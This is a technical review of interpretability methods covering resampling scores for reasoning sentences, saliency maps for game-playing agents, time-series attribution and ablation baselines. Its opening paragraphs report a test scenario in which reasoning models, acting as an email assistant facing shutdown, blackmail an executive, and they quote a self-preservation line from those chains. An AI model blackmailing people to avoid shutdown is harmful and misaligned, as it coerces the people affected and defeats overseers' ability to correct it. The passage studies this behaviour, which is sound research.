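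They applied the new measure to a test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher, whereas the original measure had given all types of sentence roughly equal scores.

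The new measure probably has its own bias, because it selects continuations by what they say later. Almost any continuation that ends in blackmail will contain a sentence planning it, so discarding continuations with such a sentence leaves mostly ones without blackmail. Planning sentences would then score high even if removing one had little effect. The finding about self-preservation is more reliable. If statements about self-preservation tend to accompany blackmail, the same selection would raise their score, yet it stayed close to zero.

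Macar and colleagues also found that the source of a replacement matters. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. Text from another source can therefore make a step look more robust than it is, so a fair control for a resampled sentence should also be resampled.

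### How far resampling controls for the moment

Resampling at the same position removes some of the ambiguity between importance and fragility. Both sets of continuations share everything before the sentence, and the model writes the replacements itself, so unnatural text doesn't explain the difference between them. If the answer is already settled, every sentence scores close to zero. But we can't tell from the score whether the original sentence was unusual among those that could have appeared there. This limitation follows from how the score is defined, and Bogdan and colleagues did not test how much it matters.

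Imagine two positions in a solution with two possible answers. At position X, half of the sentences the model might write lead to the first answer with probability 0.9, and the other half lead to it with probability 0.1. At position Y, every alternative leads to the first answer with probability 0.5, and only the sentence *S* raises this to 0.9. Suppose *S* also leads to 0.9 at X. In both places the replacements average 0.5, so the score of *S* is

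0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

At X, however, any sentence would have scored 0.51, so the score describes the position rather than the sentence. More generally, if one drops the filter and reverses the order of the two distributions, the average score over all the sentences a model might write equals the mutual information between the next sentence and the answer, which is also a property of the position.

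The missing null distribution would come from comparing replacements with each other. An experimenter would take several replacement sentences with unrelated meanings, generate 100 continuations from each, and compute the divergence between every pair of replacements. The experimenter could then check whether the divergences between the replacements and *S* are larger than these.

| | Position X | Position Y |
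|---|---|---|
| Score of *S* by the existing formula | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Average divergence between a replacement and *S* | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Average divergence between two replacements | 0.88 | 0 |

A sentence that failed this test, as *S* does at X, would still have steered the model towards one answer, but the size of its score would reflect how easily the output could change at that step. The test takes a lot of computation, since 20 replacements with 100 continuations each come to 2,000 continuations per sentence. It also needs new data, because the usual procedure draws a new replacement for each continuation.

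Some real positions seem to resemble X. Bogdan and colleagues report that the sentence types with the highest importance, planning sentences and expressions of doubt, are also the types whose replacements most often differ in meaning. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model may have many different plans that all lead to the same answer.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) examined positions without reference to the original sentence. They looked for places where the entropy of the next token, −Σ *p* log *p*, had just risen. This entropy is high when several tokens are plausible. In each mathematics problem they chose the five positions with the largest rises and the five with the smallest, and regenerated the remaining text 16 times from each. They concluded that a rise in entropy is a useful sign of a decision point. Their design measures how open a position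 is to different continuations. Because it does not hold any replacement sentence fixed, it cannot separate the effect of that sentence from chance variation in the text after it.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes four interventions on single reasoning steps: deleting the step, substituting filler, paraphrasing it, and replacing its activations with an average from other contexts. The outcomes were highly correlated, which the paper attributes to redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from other steps. This result is harder to interpret because fragility would also produce such a correlation. If almost any change to a step alters the output, paraphrasing the step would have much the same effect as deleting it, even though a paraphrase keeps the content. Differences in difficulty between problems would also produce the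 correlation.

Other methods avoid regenerating text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score earlier steps by their effect on the log-probability of later steps the model has already written. Changing a token therefore cannot change the later text, although the log-probability may still be more sensitive to changes at some steps than at others.

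### Interventions at fixed points in the reasoning

Inserting irrelevant text gives a more direct estimate of how fragile reasoning is on average. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, cut the reasoning of nine models at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of its length. At each cut they made one of seven changes and let the model continue eight times. Three of the changes were unrelated to the problem: a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters, and the opening of an argument on another topic. The other four were a false step, an invented mathematical fact, a correct step by another model, and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far.

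On 600 mathematics problems, most models nearly always reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Early changes did more damage than late ones. The large effects of single sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' work don't necessarily contradict these results, because the two studies selected their problems differently. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, whereas Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. An answer that a model reaches almost every time is hard to change at any step. Fixed cutting points can also miss a fragile step that lasts only one sentence.

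Final answers also don't reflect all of the disturbance. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by from 53 percent in one large model to 665 percent in the smallest. Measured by length, these models were fragile at the same points where their answers were robust.

Von Recum and colleagues intended the paraphrase to be harmless, but it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. They attribute this to a drop in expressed doubt. In untouched reasoning, 15.3 percent of sentences expressed doubt about earlier steps. After a paraphrase only 7.6 percent did, whereas the other changes made doubt more frequent. Adding "Wait" after a change often helped recovery on logic problems, by 20.5 percentage points when an argument on another topic had interrupted the reasoning at the 10 percent mark. The paraphrase also altered everything before the cut, while the other changes affected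 only the latest step. A paraphrase is therefore a poor null comparison for the loss of a single sentence, because it changes the style of the reasoning and much more text.

### Baselines for finding decisive tokens

Researchers can also test a claim that certain tokens are decisive by comparing rules for choosing tokens under the same intervention budget. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) let a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, solve mathematics problems while a stronger one, Qwen3-8B, occasionally took over for a single token. They placed these takeovers where the two models' predictions disagreed most, and compared this rule with choosing random positions and with choosing the earliest tokens.

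| Rule for choosing tokens | Share of tokens replaced | Accuracy | At least one of eight attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0 | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Random | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Earliest | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Greatest disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Greatest disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Small model's own uncertainty | about 8% | 65.8% | 87.2% |

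Replacing the 4 percent of tokens chosen by disagreement beat both simple baselines, although they were allowed about six times as many replacements. The choice of position therefore matters, and choosing early tokens isn't enough. But choosing tokens by the small model's own entropy did better still, with fewer replacements than the larger disagreement budget. Shen and colleagues offer this entropy rule as a variant that needs less compute, but it is also the strongest baseline. Its result leaves little reason to think that disagreement identifies decisive tokens better than uncertainty does.

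The stronger model's tokens probably have a large effect because they are inserted at uncertain positions, but that doesn't explain why they improve the answers. With disagreement-guided replacement at 13 percent, 152 of 400 problems went from no correct attempt to at least one, and three went the other way. Arbitrary changes would be unlikely to help so consistently, though they might help a little, because the small model sometimes repeats itself endlessly and any interruption could break the loop. Inserting another weak model's tokens at the same positions would show how much of the gain depends on the stronger model's choices.

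## Saliency for game-playing agents and time series

Researchers studying game-playing agents met the same difficulty earlier with input saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much the output shifts when that part changes. The agents are networks trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions that earn more reward. A game lasts thousands of frames, and fragility can differ from one frame to the next, as it does between tokens.

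### Blurring patches of an Atari screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, examined agents that had learned video games such as Pong and Breakout. Each agent's network has two outputs: a policy, which gives a probability to every action, and a value, which estimates the reward still to come. To score a location in a frame *I*, they blurred the region around it:

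*I′* = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + *A* ⊙ *M*.

Here *A* is a blurred copy of the whole frame, *M* is a mask that is strongest at the chosen location and fades with distance, and ⊙ multiplies images pixel by pixel. The blur makes the position of the ball uncertain without adding the sharp edges of a grey square. They then computed one score for the policy and one for the value:

*S*_π = ½‖*z*(*I*) − *z*(*I′*)‖² and *S*_V = ½(*V*(*I*) − *V*(*I′*))²,

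where *z* is the list of policy logits.

They tested the maps on a positive control, a case where they already knew what mattered. They trained some agents on screens with extra pixels that revealed an expert's next move, and others on screens where those pixels were random. The two groups played alike, but the maps highlighted the extra pixels only for the first group. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5 percent judged the agent trained with random pixels to have the more robust strategy. After seeing the maps, 58.1 percent did.

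The maps can therefore reveal a feature that matters, but they also highlight features that don't affect the decision. If blurring a region lowers the value of every action equally, *S*_V rises even though the best action stays ahead by the same margin. Similarly, adding a constant *c* to all *n* logits leaves every probability unchanged, but the policy score *S*_π comes to *nc*²/2, which is 2 for four actions and *c* = 1. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps. Using probabilities would remove this error, but the score would still include shifts among actions the agent was not going to take.

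These agents carry a memory vector from frame to frame. In a further experiment, Greydanus and colleagues shrank it by 1 percent and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The agents may need their memory to time the hit, but Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged that the policy might be most sensitive to any perturbation at that point. Random changes of the same size to the memory vector at each frame would have helped to separate the two explanations.

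### Scoring only the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position. The chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight it. They can also highlight a black pawn whose removal makes a different bishop move more attractive, which changes the policy but not the value of the move played.

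Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to exclude both pieces. It uses action values *Q*(*s*, *a*), the agent's expected reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. Let *â* be the action with the highest value and *s′* the state after a perturbation.

1. A softmax turns the action values into shares, and the share of the chosen action is *P*(*s*, *â*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *â*) / Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*).
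2. Specificity is the fall in this share, Δ*p* = *P*(*s*, *â*) − *P*(*s′*, *â*). It is zero if all values move together.
3. A second softmax leaves out *â* and gives the shares of the remaining actions, *P*_rem. The KL divergence *D* = D(*P*_rem(*s′*) ‖ *P*_rem(*s*)) measures how much the perturbation rearranged them.
4. Relevance is *K* = 1/(1 + *D*), which is 1 if the remaining actions kept their relative standing and approaches 0 as *D* grows.
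5. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, *S* = 2*K*Δ*p*/(*K* + Δ*p*), which is low if either is low.

Two cases, each with two actions, show the difference from a raw effect. In both, *K* is 1 because only one action remains after the chosen one is excluded.

| | All values fall | The gap narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Action values before | 10 and 8 | 10 and 8 |
| Action values after | 5 and 3 | 9.5 and 9 |
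| Raw change in the chosen action's value | 5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the chosen action | 0.88, then 0.88 | 0.88, then 0.62 |
| SARFA score | 0 | 0.41 |

A map of raw changes would give the first feature ten times the score of the second, although only the second perturbation is relevant to the choice between the actions. Even under the second perturbation, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action would act as before, since 9.5 still exceeds 9.

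In this formula, relevance usually affects the score much less than specificity does. With Δ*p* = 0.21 and *K* = 1, the score is 0.35. Halving it would take a divergence of about 5.7, which is possible only if the perturbation favours an action that previously held no more than about 0.3 percent of the remaining total.

SARFA scores from different frames also partly reflect fragility, that is, how close each decision already was. In the second case, the gap between the two actions shrank from 2 to 0.5. Had it shrunk by the same amount from 6 to 4.5, the chosen action's share would have fallen by less than 0.01, about a thirtieth as much. The scores depend on the units of reward too. Multiplying all the values in the second case by ten changes no decision but lowers the score from 0.41 to 0.013.

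To find out whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players with ratings of 1600 to 2000.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 s |
| Squared change, as in the Atari method | 40.84% | 71.0 s |
| Fall in the chosen move's value | 24.60% | 102.3 s |

Players did worse with either of the older maps than with none. The last row should be read with caution, because the paper's text describes that map as marginally better than no map. The study also measures how much a map helps players, which is different from how faithful it is to the program. A map that highlights the pieces behind a winning move gives away part of the solution, whether or not the program depends on those pieces.

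In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC stayed at 0.92 after Puri and colleagues removed a random piece that the experts had judged irrelevant or SARFA had scored as irrelevant. For Go and Atari, they show only example maps. They note that removing pieces can't reveal the importance of an empty square, and that removing them one at a time ignores how pieces depend on each other.

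### How critical a state is

Some researchers want to know when an agent's decision matters, rather than which feature it depends on. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists critical states among the materials for summarising an agent's behaviour. A simple measure of how critical a state is takes the spread of its action values:

*C*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*).

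If all actions lead to about the same reward, *C* is close to zero and the choice hardly matters. The formula contains the state and the actions but no individual feature, so it doesn't measure how much the ball or the scoreboard matters.

A critical state need not be fragile either, because a large spread means that the choice of action matters, not that it is easily changed. With only two actions, the spread is also the margin between them, so the choice is hardest to overturn where the spread is largest. With three actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the spread is 10, but a slight perturbation could switch the agent from the first action to the second, which is worth only 0.1 less.

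Feature scores can also depend on the moment at which they are computed. In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) change one feature by a small amount *δ*, let the change carry over to any features that depend on it, and divide the resulting change in the action by *δ*. They applied this to a simulated car that uses maximum acceleration and then maximum braking to stop at its goal. The importance of the car's position peaked at time steps 303 to 322, around the switch to braking. The car's position relative to the goal determines the action throughout the journey, but a small change in it alters the action only near the switch.

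In the card game Blackjack, Wang and colleagues also measured changes in action value. They report that the features' importance was highest at the first step, and explain that this state was closest to the point where the agent would choose differently. They also single out steps 2 and 5 for the ace, because having or lacking one there would change the best move. A peak shared by all features reflects the agent's situation at that step, so a peak confined to one feature is better evidence about that feature.

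Neither version of the score is sufficient alone. At most steps, changing the player's hand total by one point left the action unchanged, so the action-based score was zero even though the hand is obviously relevant. The value-based score can be high for features that don't affect which action is best. In a simulated irrigation problem, for example, crop pests reduce the harvest, and therefore the value of every action, but don't affect how much water the agent should use. Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based score by default and the value-based one as a supplement. They also warn against comparing scores computed with different values of *δ*.

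### Subtracting the change that comes with time

In hospital monitoring, a model's prediction may shift each time new measurements arrive. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed a score called FIT (Feature Importance in Time) that takes this shift as its starting point. Let *X*₀:ₜ be all the measurements up to time *t*, and let *x*_S,ₜ be the new value of feature *S*. The importance of that value for the predicted outcome *y* is

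*I*(*S*, *t*) = D[ *p*(*y* | *X*₀:ₜ) ‖ *p*(*y* | *X*₀:ₜ₋₁) ] − D[ *p*(*y* | *X*₀:ₜ) ‖ *p*(*y* | *X*₀:ₜ₋₁, *x*_S,ₜ) ].

The first term is the total shift in the prediction during the time step. The second is the part of the shift that remains unexplained when the model is given only the new value of *S*. To calculate the second term, FIT uses a separate generative model to draw plausible values for the other features, given the past and the new value of *S*, and averages the resulting predictions. This should cause less distortion from out-of-distribution inputs than filling the gaps with arbitrary numbers.

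Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 20 to 80 percent in one step. The first term is 0.83. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 70 percent, the second term is 0.03 and the heart rate scores 0.81. A measurement that alone would have left the risk at 20 percent scores 0, and one that would have lowered it to 10 percent scores −0.53.

No feature can score more than the total shift, so a step at which the prediction stays the same produces no positive scores. This prevents FIT from highlighting a feature repeatedly while nothing new happens, but it also hides measurements that cancel each other out. If the risk stays at 50 percent although the heart rate alone would have raised it to 80, the heart rate scores −0.22. The largest possible score still varies from step to step. Dividing by the total shift would give the share of the shift that a feature explains,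 which is 97 percent for the heart rate in the first example.

Also unlike ablation, FIT supplies one feature while the others are missing. Like patching an intact activation into a corrupted run, this tests whether the feature is enough to produce the prediction. If two measurements carry the same information, both can score high even though the model needs only one of them.

Tonekaboni and colleagues compared FIT with seven other methods, including occlusion and several based on gradients. In three simulations where the correct attributions were known, they measured each method's agreement with them by the area under the precision–recall curve. For models trained on intensive-care records, they chose patients whose condition had changed markedly or who were likely to need treatment, deleted each patient's 50 highest-scoring observations, and measured how far the model's AUC fell.

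| Test | FIT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated spikes | 0.866 | 0.932 |
| Simulated changes of state | 0.171 | 0.041 |
| Simulated switches between features | 0.159 | 0.048 |
| Predicting death: fall in AUC | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| Predicting treatment: fall in AUC | 0.050 | 0.072 |

FIT's clearest lead is in the simulations with changing states, but the scoring there favours FIT's definition of importance. In the state simulation, one feature determines the outcome for as long as a state lasts, yet Tonekaboni and colleagues counted that feature as important only at the time step when the state changed. A method that highlighted the feature throughout the state would correctly identify what the model uses but score lower. The results support using FIT to find which new measurement changed a prediction, but support it less clearly as a general measure of what a model depends on.

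### Testing what the maps show

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing agents in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 90 papers, and only three of those claims had any further experimental support. They then tested three typical claims by changing the state of the game and had the game render a new, valid screen, whereas saliency methods alter pixels directly.

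Atrey and colleagues tested the popular claim, based on saliency maps, that Breakout agents learn to aim at a gap in the wall of bricks. They shifted the wall sideways. If the gap itself explained the saliency, the highlight should have moved with it at about the same strength, but it weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Part of the saliency therefore depended on the gap's location. The agent may be more fragile to perturbations in some parts of the screen, or it may have learned to use gaps only where it usually makes them.

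In the maze game Amidar, saliency maps strongly highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. Across the alterations, changes in saliency and reward correlated at only 0.04 to 0.27. They also found almost no relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, although the maps had appeared to show one. They concluded that researchers can use saliency maps to form hypotheses about an agent but not to confirm them.

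In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games: occlusion with a black patch, the blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME. The last two are general-purpose methods that hide many random combinations of regions. For each state, they started from a fully hidden screen and uncovered about 1.2 percent of its pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the map is good, this should restore the agent's original output quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

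They ran this test with black and with randomly coloured pixels as the cover. They also separated two outputs: the state value, for which they used the chosen action's *Q*-value, and the action value, meaning the advantage of that action over the alternatives. These are some of the results for Pac-Man:

| Map | State value, black cover | Action value, black cover | State value, random cover | Action value, random cover |
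|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With a black cover, occlusion did best on the state value and SARFA did best on the action value, as their formulas suggest. A raw change in value is therefore a reasonable measure of what affects the agent's prospects, but a poor guide to why it chose a particular action. With a random cover, a map of random numbers beat occlusion, the blur method and SARFA on the state value. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method on the action value.

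The ranking depended on the perturbation used to make each map. When Huber and colleagues used grey patches instead of black ones, occlusion's result for the state value rose from 0.54 to 2.98 with a random cover but fell to about the level of a random map with a black cover. Blurring also did well with one cover and badly with the other, although it was meant to avoid this dependence on colour. Each map describes how an agent responds to one kind of perturbation, so agreement between a map and a test is weak evidence if both hide pixels in the same way.

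The benchmark also supports the objection to scoring all actions together. Huber and colleagues found that randomising the output layer's weights barely altered the blur maps until they changed the formula to score only the chosen action. Their appendix, however, gives SARFA's *K* as the divergence *D* itself, not as 1/(1 + *D*). If their software used the printed formula, their SARFA results are for a different score, one that is zero when a perturbation leaves the remaining actions in the same proportions.

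### Controlled comparisons since 2025

Saliency maps remain widely used. In a survey of papers published up to 2024, Saulières counted 54 works that explain an agent's actions by the importance of features, most commonly with saliency maps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) criticise the habit of interpreting saliency maps from a few frames by eye. They instead add up the saliency within each object, such as the ball or the bricks, average it over a fixed set of screens, and compare agents under controlled conditions. They mainly compute saliency by tracing the output back through the network's layers, and they repeat their key results with gradients and with perturbations.

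Beylier and colleagues compared Breakout agents trained with DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO, using ten agents for each algorithm. By the end of training, about 60 percent of the saliency fell on the bricks for the DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20 percent for the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the other agents played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which cover a similar number of pixels, and no group of agents did measurably worse.

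This design rules out two explanations based on fragility. The DQN agents were not sensitive to every change of colour, since they tolerated the control, and recolouring the bricks did not disrupt every agent. The remaining explanation is that the DQN agents depended on the bricks in particular, as the saliency profiles had indicated. The experiment covers a single game, and the control matches only the approximate number of pixels recoloured, not the size of the change inside the network.

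Saliency also matched behaviour in a version of Pong with two balls, only one of which earned rewards. The unrewarded ball kept some saliency throughout training. In 100 trials where the agents could reach only one ball, they usually went for the rewarded ball, which had the higher saliency, but sometimes played the other. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences, so the choice did not depend on colour alone.

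## What to put in place of a removed component

To switch off a component, an experimenter must replace its output with other numbers, because later layers still take input from that point. The choice of numbers affects the result, just as the colour of the covering patches did for the Atari maps. No value is neutral for every component and task. Many replacements shift the network's state and also carry information that is false for the current input.

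### What each replacement removes and inserts

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's output on an input *x* into two parts:

*a*(*x*) = *μ* + *δ*(*x*),

where *μ* is the average output over a reference set of inputs and *δ*(*x*) is the deviation from it on this input. Zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling inserts the component's output on another input drawn at random, so it keeps *μ* and exchanges one deviation for another.

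The three methods therefore perturb the network by different distances. The average squared length of each method's perturbation follows from the formula, where *V* is the average of ‖*δ*(*x*)‖² over the reference set.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it inserts | Average squared length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Average and deviation | A value the component may never produce | ‖*μ*‖² + *V* |
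| Mean | Deviation | A blend that may match no real output | *V* |
| Resampling | Deviation | The deviation of an unrelated input | 2*V* |
| Counterfactual | Whatever differs between two matched prompts | The matching details of the other prompt | Depends on the pair |
| Added noise | Some of the information, more as the noise grows | Random values | Set by the experimenter |

Replacing a component's output with zero takes the network furthest from familiar conditions when the component's average output is large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason, and repeats its zero ablations of whole circuits using means instead. A mean can be just as unfamiliar. If a head always writes either a vector *v* or its opposite, equally often, its average is zero, which it never writes. Resampling always uses a value that the component does produce, so it is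 a useful check on size-matched nulls. However, the resampled value may conflict with other components' outputs on the current input. Counterfactual replacement (activation patching from a matched prompt) causes fewer conflicts because the two prompts share most of their words.

Mean ablation and resampling also leave intact whatever is the same throughout the reference set. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, show this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One attention head needs only the positions of the characters from the input. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling the connection from the input to this head changes nothing and makes the connection appear irrelevant, whereas zeroing it removes the positions and makes it appear essential.

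Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model, and all three seemed to make mistakes. The algorithms used or approximated resampling, but the list of correct connections assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a list that assumed resampling and had all three algorithms ablate individual connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly. Both lists are correct, but only the zero-ablation list counts working out the positions as part of the task.

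Added noise may create a different problem by stopping parts of the model from working normally. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by swapping a key word for a similar one or by adding noise to its embedding, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. When they located factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring MLP blocks was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped words. In a task about names, the two methods picked out different attention heads. With noise, one early head appeared to harm performance, although earlier work had found that it helps by detecting a repeated name. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, so the noise had probably disrupted the head. Zhang and Nanda regard this evidence as tentative, but recommend swapping words.

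### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later layers would have used, and only this damage counts towards importance as defined earlier. Spoofing is damage from what the new value adds. The new value may make later layers treat the input as a different input, or it may conflict with information from other components and produce a state unlike any in training.

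Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels that relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. A sensible output without this information would give each label a probability of 0.5, and its KL divergence from the original output would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. The inserted value is one the component normally produces, so a check for out-of-distribution activations would not detect the problem.

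Li and Janson call a method total ablation if the replacement value, whether fixed or random, is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean and resampled values all qualify. Adding noise is only partial ablation, because the result still depends on the original value. Counterfactual replacement is also partial, because the matched prompt has much in common with the original prompt.

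### The constant that does the least damage

All total ablations delete everything the component carried about the current input, so any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output and *f*(*x*; *a*) its output when the component has the value *a*. The average damage from a constant *a* is

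*g*(*a*) = average over *x* of D[ *f*(*x*) ‖ *f*(*x*; *a*) ],

and optimal ablation uses the constant *a*\* that makes *g* smallest. Its loss gap is *G*_opt = *g*(*a*\*).

No total ablation can have a smaller gap, and the proof is short:

1. A total ablation draws its replacement *A* independently of *x*.
2. For any particular draw *A* = *a*, the inputs are therefore distributed as before, and the average damage is *g*(*a*).
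3. The method's overall gap *G* is the average of *g*(*A*) over all draws.
4. Every *g*(*A*) is at least *g*(*a*\*), so their average is too, and *G* ≥ *G*_opt.

The excess *G* − *G*_opt is due to spoofing, because the damage can be as low as *G*_opt even when the network loses all of the component's information about the input. The proof does not cover partial ablation, where the replacement can vary with the input and preserve useful information.

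Li and Janson tested the idea on the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks separately. They found each optimal constant by starting from the component's average output and adjusting it by gradient descent. For counterfactual replacement, they used the same sentences with other names chosen at random.

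| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Average gap over all components | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing made up about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. Optimal ablation also gave the component ranking closest to that of counterfactual replacement, without requiring hand-made pairs of prompts. The two methods gave similar gaps for the median component, but the average gap was more than eight times as large under counterfactual replacement. A few components must account for most of that difference, probably because their counterfactual values point the model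 towards the wrong names.

Li and Janson fit the optimal constant to one task, so it can supply any information that is true of every prompt in that task. For example, every prompt in the indirect-object task calls for a name, so a head that only signals "a name comes next" would have an optimal gap close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want a circuit to include that mechanism, and mean ablation to those who take it for granted. Gradient descent may also miss the best constant, and for some components every possible constant may pass a little false information to later layers. In both cases *G*_opt overstates the effect of deletion.

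The size of the optimal gap also doesn't establish specificity. If the gap is small, a constant does nearly as well on this task, perhaps because another component carries the same information. A large gap means that the network needs information that varies with the input, but the same component might matter equally for every other task. The method also doesn't compare the effect with that of unrelated perturbations, so fragility at the component's location can still inflate the gap.

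### Massive activations

Li and Janson did not ablate the first token position in either zero or optimal ablation. The activations there are the same for every input, and attention heads may attend to that position by default when no other token is relevant. Research on unusually large activations suggests that a model can depend heavily on this position.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers in the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. These massive values occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141, while the median magnitude was about 0.2.

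Sun and colleagues replaced these activations at the layer where they first appear. They then measured perplexity and accuracy on five tasks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and it rises as predictions get worse.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | LLaMA2-7B: accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | LLaMA2-13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
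| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as "fixed but important biases", meaning constants that the model needs but that carry no information about the input. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of activations of about median magnitude and saw no loss of performance. This control matches the number of activations but not the size of the change. Zeroing a value of 2,557 changes the state more than ten thousand times as much as zeroing one of 0.2, so the comparison can't separate the role of these particular activations from the effect of any change that large.

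Later work shows that size alone does not explain the collapse. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applied the same definition (above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median) to a wider range of models. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B and from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Setting them to their mean was almost always harmless. The study found nothing that clearly predicts which models will collapse. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to the layer where they emerge and finds that the affected token's state then stays much the same across diverse inputs. Loosening this consistency improved performance on several tasks, so the constant a model has learned need not be the best one.

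Whether massive activations are important depends on what they are claimed to do. If the question is whether they can be deleted to save memory, the zero-ablation result is the relevant one, and in LLaMA2-7B it is a strong reason not to delete them. The mean-ablation result is more useful for judging what they contribute to the model's reading of a particular text, and it suggests they contribute almost nothing. Their role resembles that of a permissive brain area.

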